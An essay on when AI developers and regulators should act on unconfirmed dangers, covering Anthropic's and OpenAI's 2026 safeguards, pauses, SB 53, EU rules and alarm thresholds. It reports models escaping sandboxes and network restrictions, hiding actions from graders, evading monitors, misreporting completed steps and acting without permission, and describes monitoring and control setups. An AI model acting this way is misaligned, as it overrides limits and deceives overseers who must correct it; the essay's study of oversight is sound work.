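Suppose that a test leaves probability p that a model has a dangerous ability. Safeguards cost c and work perfectly, and without them the ability leads to a harm of size H. The company should then add the safeguards when

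p × H > c, or p > c/H

If the safeguards cost 100 and the harm would cost 2,000, the company should act once p, the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, exceeds 5%. If it waits until p exceeds 50%, it accepts an expected loss of up to 1,000 to save 100. For severe harms, it therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, at least if the safeguards are affordable.

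In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, which it called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, although it had not established whether the model needed them. Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. When it released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had concluded that ASL-3 was unnecessary but warned that a model might need it in the near future.

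The measures included software that checked users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The software moderately increased the cost of running the model and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limited how much data could leave its secure systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights, which are very large.

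Anthropic thus needed little proof of danger, but it specified which danger it meant. It designed the checks on users only for these kinds of weapons. The controls on theft were more widely useful, because a developer loses control of a stolen model whatever the thief wants it for. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Without such an option, a company that acts on mere doubt will keep adding safeguards and never remove them.

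In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, a risk report can discuss a worry about an undescribed danger that fits no threshold, but outsiders will find it harder to identify a point at which Anthropic has to stop.

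### Astra's designation

OpenAI had also been acting on risks it had not confirmed. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a general practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

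The best-documented case is Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

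Because of this doubt, OpenAI immediately stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

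A doubt about hacking thus led to a safeguard that could also catch other misbehaviour. This side effect is probably the most useful thing the rule does about dangers nobody has described.

Over the next three weeks OpenAI looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

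A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's description of what Astra can do matches the first condition. A browser and an operating system are important examples but hardly amount to many systems, so OpenAI seems to have read that condition cautiously, which was probably right. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay written when the framework came out, called the threshold extremely high, and a developer that waited until a model had met every word of either condition would have learned of the danger very late.

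OpenAI was less strict about what had to happen next. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it designated Astra without publishing an update and described its new safeguards in blog posts instead. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest one published. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first expressed doubt.

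OpenAI can reply that it did delay parts of the work and that the new protections were real. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had other defences in case it failed to refuse. But the company decided what a Critical model required after it had one, and then judged whether it had met the requirement, which is what people who want rules fixed in advance are trying to prevent.

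### The limits of ruling out

Ruling out a capability takes a lot of testing. If a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the same one-in-twenty standard used for *Challenger*'s nine good flights. After 100 failures in a row, it could still be about 3%. Both figures assume that the testers got the best out of the model. OpenAI treats capability test results as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a fixed probability.

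Better general reasoning makes danger harder to rule out in every area at once. Developers usually begin with fairly easy tests, since a model that fails them probably can't do anything more dangerous. OpenAI explains that such tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. A stronger reasoner will pass more of the easy tests in biology, hacking and AI research. The developer may then have to treat it as dangerous in several areas, even without having found a new way it could cause harm in any of them.

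A developer cannot extend the rule to dangers that nobody has named. It can test whether a model is able to take over a particular simulated network, and so can rule that danger out. But no test could rule out that a model might do something terrible that nobody has thought of, so a company that required this would never release anything. Such a requirement would rest on what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument. Limiting the rule to a list of named harms makes it usable, but means it will miss harms that are not on the list.

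A company can choose to withhold a model over problems outside the risk areas it tracks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it continued with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release because of this behaviour, not because the model had reached a new threshold in a tracked area. Altman described this as an ordinary decision about a product that would not have been good for users. Companies often hold back poor products and don't need a threat model to do so, but nothing obliges them to make the same decision next time.

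### Safety cases before training

A developer can also require evidence of safety before it continues training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reward-based training of the most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would take the form of safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

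The requirement would apply during training, when a model's abilities are still changing and nobody knows what they will be. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only if the company believes that a model has reached or will reach the Critical level in a tracked area. The proposal would require an argument that every such training run is safe, even if nobody had a particular worry about it.

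Whether this covers an undescribed danger depends on the argument. If the developer lists the ways a model could do harm and explains why each will fail, the list may be incomplete, which is also the problem with the inability argument. The developer could instead argue that the model is contained. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and that it sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its systems. A model that can't reach the outside world can't attack a hospital, copy itself to another company's servers, or do many of the things nobody has thought of. Containment could still fail in an unforeseen way, and it doesn't help once the model is released to customers.

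By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During training, it also measured how well monitors could follow a model's reasoning. But OpenAI conducts the reviews itself. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, "may" review the decisions, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The September proposal described OpenAI's own idea of good practice and did not bind other developers. thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. He also noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

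Two months later OpenAI went further and backed Pachocki's idea of limits tied to log-perplexity. It argued in that proposal that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Such a limit would not need a list of harms, whereas the company's existing framework still requires a causal route to harm before OpenAI tracks anything.

### The European Union's rules

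EU law uses training compute, a general measure, to decide which models need special attention. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Regulators don't have to show what the model could do. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

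The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code also requires companies to list other risks that their models could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to decide which of these are systemic. It names model abilities that companies should consider as possible sources of risk, including long-term planning, using tools, automating AI research and recognising tests. Companies must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and their evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected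 behaviour.

This comes closer to OpenAI's abandoned 2023 promise than anything in the companies' own frameworks. A developer with a vague worry about a model's planning must investigate it and, if the worry holds up, write the threat model. But the developer has to reduce a risk only after identifying it as systemic. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a developer could say that it did not foresee a danger nobody had described.

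The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the Code. It describes a process for identifying risks that draws on OpenAI's own research, outside experts and government agencies, but the risks it lists are the same four that the Code requires of everyone. OpenAI may have searched for other risks and found none that qualified, but readers cannot tell, because the summary does not describe any candidates the company considered and rejected. The European Commission can ask for more, and the Act gave it the power to fine these developers from August 2026.

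### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. (If McCandlish's figures count training in the same way as the law, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the limit.)

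The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a single incident must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

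Evading control is the broadest of these because it describes how people lose authority over a model, not what the model does next. A safety team worried about a planner that nobody can monitor would have to use this part of the definition, and would still need to explain how the loss of control could lead to deaths or damage on that scale.

Developers also have to tell the state about some events before anyone comes to harm. For example, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Some of what Mills's sources described in November 2026, such as models that write a cover story for the people monitoring them, might qualify. The sources said this happened in internal tests, though, so a company could argue that the exception for tests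 applied. Large developers must also regularly summarise for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

SB 53 turns part of a company's own rules into legal duties. For OpenAI, the document that counts is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The instruction to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework. The highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same definition as Critical, but the table of tiers doesn't attach that instruction to it. If OpenAI ignored the instruction, it might break its own commitment without violating SB 53.

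OpenAI has since asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Those rules could use a list of dangerous abilities, like the one in SB 53, or a general measure, like the EU's. The choice would largely decide whether the rules covered a danger that nobody has described.

### What staff can report

SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting that the developer has violated the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter.

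It is unclear how California's courts will read "specific". A strict reading would require the employee to describe an incident, which amounts to having a threat model. A looser reading would require only that the danger come from something identifiable the company is doing, such as running a certain model without monitoring.

The outcome of a long dispute over similar words in federal law somewhat supports the looser reading. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that there were too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and that accidents had increased on a parkway with two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. The board that hears such cases then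 found her statements were protected, and in 2011 ordered the government to reinstate her.

Chambers could not have said who would crash or when. Much like the OpenAI employees who sent emails about monitoring in 2026, she had identified a missing safeguard. But she could also point to a rise in accidents, and an employee who worries about a new kind of model may have no such record. The federal decision also does not bind California's courts.

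The table gives a plausible reading of how SB 53 would treat four reports.

| What the employee reports | A specific and substantial danger? | A violation of the law? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model reasons far better, and this seems dangerous | Probably not | No |
| Monitors now miss much of what a model with strong hacking skills does | Possibly, as a risk that it evades control | Only if the company has failed to follow its published framework |
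| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Not by itself | Probably |
| A model can attack hospital networks by itself, and outsiders can get round its safeguards | Probably, if the possible harm is large enough | Perhaps not |

An employee with only a bad feeling about a new capability is better protected when reporting a skipped procedure than when reporting the feeling. If a developer promised in its published framework to search for unknown risks, staff could report a failure to search without knowing what the search would have found. Few developers have made this promise, so staff mostly lack this option under current frameworks.

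The special protection also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Some researchers who train a model, and so see its gains first, may fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, but it does not cover a danger that breaks no law. OpenAI's own policy is broader in that it allows any employee to raise concerns about how the company implements its Preparedness Framework and to request a summary of test results, with limits for highly sensitive information.

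In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, had asked for much more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who made risk-related confidential information public after these channels had failed.

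The letter referred to "risk-related concerns" without requiring them to be specific, so a worry with no threat model would have qualified. Companies had some reason to resist, since a right to publish confidential information because of a vague worry could expose trade secrets or help attackers. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and other legitimate interests, and they wanted public disclosure protected only as a last resort.

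SB 53 granted part of what the letter asked for, mainly the anonymous channel and the ban on retaliation. The EU Code is looser about what staff may report. Its signatories promise not to punish workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if the workers have reasonable grounds to think it is true. Neither gives staff an independent organisation to report to, which the letter also requested. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to a private research group such as METR, even when the company has asked the group to investigate.

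## When should a safety team raise an alarm?

Even where the law protects a report, someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify it. An alarm here means a request that people with authority change their plans, for example by pausing a training run. A safety team can be right to raise an alarm it expects to be false, as long as the alarm would do much less harm than it might prevent.

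### The alarm threshold

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p, and the danger would cause a loss L if nobody acted. Raising the alarm costs C, mostly in delayed work. If the danger is real, the alarm averts a share r of the loss. On average it averts p × r × L, which is more than it costs if

p > C / (r × L)

The share r distinguishes this rule from the one for safeguards that work perfectly. Executives may ignore an alarm, or pause the work and still not find the problem.

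The dollar figures in this example and the ones that follow are invented. If a pause costs $0.2 billion and the alarm would avert 30% of a $100 billion harm, the threshold is 0.67%, or one chance in 150.

The team also needs an estimate of p. Suppose it put p at 0.1% before it saw some new test results. It should raise the alarm if a dangerous model is at least about 6.7 times as likely as a harmless one to produce those results. A ratio of ten, for example, would raise p to about 1%, which is enough to justify the alarm, while a ratio of five would raise it to only 0.5%, which is not.

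When p is 1%, about 99 in 100 alarms will be false. A hundred pauses would cost $20 billion and avert $30 billion of harm on average, so the policy is still worthwhile. But the first twenty alarms have an 82% chance of all being false, and by then many managers would have stopped listening.

C should include this loss of credibility, along with any direct harm from the precaution, such as the illnesses that followed the swine flu vaccinations. If each false alarm costs another $0.1 billion because people take the next one less seriously, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the ten-to-one evidence is not quite enough to reach it. The team can limit the loss of credibility by giving a probability. If it says there is a 1% chance of serious danger and nothing happens, nobody can fairly say it was wrong.

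### What a pause has to teach

The value of r depends mostly on what people do during the pause. If they resume after two weeks with the same model, the same safeguards and no new knowledge, they have only postponed the harm. If r is 1% instead of 30%, the threshold in the example rises from 0.67% to 20%. A team that asks for a pause should therefore be able to list what it would test or repair during it, and which results would change the plan.

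In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people will know more about the costs and benefits later. Developing the area is irreversible, while preserving it lets people decide once they know more. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a reason to develop less than the expected benefits alone would suggest, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. They called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

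Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose publication has a 99% chance of bringing $1 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. In billions of dollars, its expected value is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

This is positive, so publishing now is better than never publishing. But the developer could first spend $0.1 billion on tests that would reveal the danger, if there is one, with probability d. If it publishes only when the tests find nothing, the expected value is

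0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × (1 − d) × 50 − 0.1 = 0.39 + 0.5d

Testing first is better than publishing immediately if d is above 20%. It is worth $0.89 billion with perfect tests but only $0.39 billion with useless ones, which is less than the value of publishing immediately.

The argument for raising an alarm is strongest just before an irreversible step, such as publishing weights or connecting a powerful model to the internet. The argument is weaker for stopping a training run on isolated computers, because the developer can stop it just as easily next week. This holds only if the isolation works, which OpenAI could not assume in 2026.

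### When the inputs are guesses

When the risk is unspecified, the team has to guess both L and p. Suppose the loss could be anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion, and reasonable people put the initial probability between 0.01% and 1%. The threshold then lies between 0.07% and 6.7%, and after the ten-to-one evidence, p lies between 0.1% and 9%. Because these ranges overlap, the formula can support either raising the alarm or staying quiet, depending on which estimates the team uses.

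The calculation breaks down if someone treats human extinction as a practically infinite loss. The threshold then falls to zero and any worry, however slight, justifies an alarm, which is the same problem that Pascal's wager has. The "ten times as likely" estimate is also shaky, because nobody can say how often a dangerous model would produce a given result without some idea of what makes it dangerous.

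Colleagues can still use the formula to find out what they disagree about. Two people who both put p at 1% may differ because one expects to learn something from a pause and the other doesn't. They can settle that by looking at the plan for the pause, without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. But a team that has to act within hours needs something simpler, such as a pre-agreed list of what to look for and how to respond.

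### Warning signs

A jump in ability is only a surprise if someone made a forecast first. Forecasts are much less accurate for single tasks than for averages across tasks, so an average score 20 points above the forecast deserves attention, while a gap of that size on one task is nearly routine.

When a model succeeds in a field where its developer did little training, as Mythos Preview did in hacking, this suggests that skills are carrying over from other fields and that the list of dangers to test for may be out of date. The team should first check whether the training data contained more relevant material than anyone realised, since that could also explain the success.

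A test is saturated when a model gets nearly everything right. The score then shows that the model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench had this problem.

Some of the most useful signs appear outside the test suite. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models would stop and return to the user when a restriction blocked them. OpenAI found that its new long-running model often kept trying, and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Noticing this change did not require a threat model.

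Anthropic used software to review several hundred thousand records from Mythos Preview's training and found that the model had occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. The model tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or about 100 per million. In every case that Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

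Less readable reasoning matters because it makes other signs harder to see. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In a few training episodes, the model reasoned about how a grader would score its work but did not write this reasoning down, and in one of them it considered how to hide some of its actions from the grader. Anthropic had not used the method on earlier models, so the 29% could be a sharp rise, a fall or no change. A team that wants to use a measurement as a warning sign needs to start taking it before there is cause for worry, so that it has earlier results to compare.

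Several warning signs together can be weaker evidence than they appear, because they may not be independent. Two independent signs, each five times as likely if a model is dangerous than if it is not, would raise the probability of danger from 0.1% to 2.4%. But a model that reasons better will tend to beat forecasts, do well in new fields and saturate tests whether or not it is dangerous, so those three signs together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Attempts to get around restrictions are better evidence, because a harmless model is less likely to make them.

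### From a second review to a halt

Most signs justify a closer look before they justify stopping anything. The table gives one reasonable way to match responses to signs.

| Sign | Second review | If the sign holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Average score far above the forecast | Another team repeats the tests and checks for leaked answers | Delay wider internal use until specialists have tested related fields |
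| Success in an untrained field | Specialists try to write a threat model | Apply the safeguards for the most similar known danger |
| Saturated test | The team builds a harder test from new material | Treat the model as above the danger threshold until better tests show otherwise |
| Behaviour that no test covers | Staff search old records for similar cases | Remove tools and network access, and pause runs of the same kind |
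| Less readable reasoning | Staff check whether other monitors catch planted misbehaviour | Give the model no new access until they do |

Halting all advanced training makes sense if people cannot contain a model or cannot tell which other runs have the same problem. A list like this could have helped the directors who reportedly received the Q* letter, because a second review would have been a sensible response to a model that did school mathematics.

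To choose between two responses, a team should compare the extra cost of the stronger one with the extra harm it would avert. The stronger response is better if

p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((r₂ − r₁) × L)

where C₁ and r₁ belong to the weaker response and C₂ and r₂ to the stronger one. The next table keeps the $100 billion loss.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Better than the row above if p exceeds |
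|---|---|---|---|
| Second review | $1 million | 5% | 0.02% (compared with doing nothing) |
| Two-week pause | $200 million | 30% | 0.8% |
| Halt for several months | $5 billion | 60% | 16% |

If p is 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $10 billion. A halt lowers that to $9 billion, including its own cost, and the pause lowers it to $7.2 billion. People who argue about whether to halt or carry on can easily miss that the pause is better than both. The second review is worth its cost even if p is the 0.1% the team began with, so it should be routine for every major new model.

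### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic added a review of this kind for Mythos Preview. It used to let staff use a new model as soon as evaluations during training suggested that the model was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic first kept it out of internal tools in which it could act by itself, such as the coding agent Claude Code. For 24 hours, only a small group could use it. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

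During those 24 hours, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal activity) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They audited the model's behaviour, once normally and once while suppressing its awareness of being tested. They tested whether it could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately underperforming, and how well it could reason without writing anything down. They also gave it a week's worth of real requests from Anthropic's programmers. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before they lifted the block.

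The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only during later internal use. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in that period, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. It says the review missed this behaviour because the automated auditor had trouble faking very long tasks convincingly, the small group of testers could not try as many situations as the whole staff later did, and the time limit encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in a day.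 Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing one such attempt.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. The review deserves attention because Anthropic acted on a general gain in capability, before any incident and without knowing what the model might do. It was worth a day's delay even though it caught only some of the problems. Anthropic was right to keep monitoring afterward, which is how it found the rest. The company plans to repeat the review with later models and to rehearse the tests on earlier versions.

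### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further in August and September 2026, though both times models had already broken out of their restrictions. The August pause was a response to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then resumed this work piece by piece under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

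The news outlet CNA wrote that OpenAI had paused much of its model development, but OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It continued smaller training runs and moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. OpenAI mentioned great cost and delays but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot estimate C.

OpenAI kept the largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The company described these in general terms, such as stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour, and outsiders could not check whether the run met them.

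About three weeks later, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's rule for serious alarms allowed 30 minutes. Even a good threshold for raising alarms is of little use unless a person or an automatic system stops the run in time.

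The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

During this pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's account of how these weaknesses let agents move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training. It also reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

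One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, so the pause also benefited people with no connection to OpenAI.

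It is hard to say how much future harm the pauses averted. The September escape shows that the August repairs were incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a company decides for itself when to end a pause, it should at least let someone else check the repairs.

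### The demand for proof of danger

OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. In practice, the effect of this commitment depends largely on who has to prove what. If work continues until someone establishes that the risk is unacceptable, a team with a vague worry will nearly always lose the argument.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, were in this position on the evening of 27 January 1986. They advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and the forecast was far colder. NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's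 managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident that they had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. They could not, partly because inspectors had found seal damage after a warm flight too. But the commission noticed that the discussion had left out the flights without damage. When it included them, seals had been damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 launched at 66°F or above.

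The engineers' evidence did not prove that the launch would fail, but postponing it would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew, so they should have needed only modest evidence. NASA's officials could have asked Thiokol to show that the seals would work in the cold, which nobody at Thiokol could have done.

### Habit, deadlines and who pays

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damaged seals long before that evening. The design was supposed to prevent any hot gas damage to the seals. When flights returned with damage, engineers analysed it, found reasons to consider it acceptable, and took the next safe landing as support for their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone being reckless, because each step can look reasonable to the people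 taking it.

In the same way, AI developers could get used to models that escape restrictions. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview's behaviour manageable but wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". A team can guard against getting used to escapes by writing down a limit before training begins. For instance, it could decide to stop a run if more than one episode in 100,000 ends in a successful escape. Mythos Preview got around network restrictions at about ten times the limit in this invented example. Anyone who wants to raise the limit later should have to explain why to people outside the project.

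Under a deadline, like the one OpenAI's executives faced when they received the emails about monitoring, the downside of raising an alarm is certain and immediate, while the harm it warns about is only possible. It helps to decide before anyone announces a release date what evidence would delay the release.

The people who decide may also bear most of the cost of a pause but little of the harm. In the first example, suppose that the company would pay only $5 billion of the $100 billion loss and the public would bear the rest. If its executives consider only the company's own money, they will want p to exceed

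0.2 / (0.3 × 5) = 13%

which is about 20 times the threshold for society as a whole. They could be perfectly rational and still reject an alarm that everyone else would want them to act on. This is a strong reason to have someone outside the company hear about the danger as well.

### Telling the government

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a way to report dual-use AI capabilities, which could seriously threaten public safety but may also help with defence. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, research organisations and universities. It adapts a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw privately tell those who can fix it before making it public.

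O'Brien and colleagues divide the work among three groups. Finders, such as developers, outside evaluators and independent researchers, report a capability. A coordinator, preferably within the US government, sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, who can act on them. The defenders include government agencies, AI companies and businesses such as those that make DNA to order.

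In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells a coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting such systems, and CISA checks the result. More generally, the government could order tests of similar models to see whether they have the same ability, or use the model to find and repair flaws. The developer could pause its work, and companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run the model. These measures help only if hostile groups do not yet know about the capability or cannot get access to it.

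A report that a model reasons much better would be harder to act on than a report of the Brotli flaw. OpenAI knew what was wrong with Brotli and whom to tell, but no software patch would protect people against better reasoning. The proposal quotes US congressman Ted Lieu, who accepted that people might be right to fear advanced models but said that, before legislating, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Many of the experts thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions might lead companies worried about liability to send the coordinator too many reports, while others might keep quiet because they were not sure the law would protect them.

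O'Brien and colleagues would widen the list of reportable capabilities to include long-term planning and a model's awareness of its own situation. They also suggest that a worrying tendency to cause extreme harm might be worth reporting, even though it is not a capability. A team could then report an unexplained jump in planning without a complete threat model. The coordinator could compare reports from several developers, which no single company can do. A jump seen by three of them would probably have come from general progress, and a pause at one company would achieve little. If only one had seen it, the government would know to investigate that developer first.

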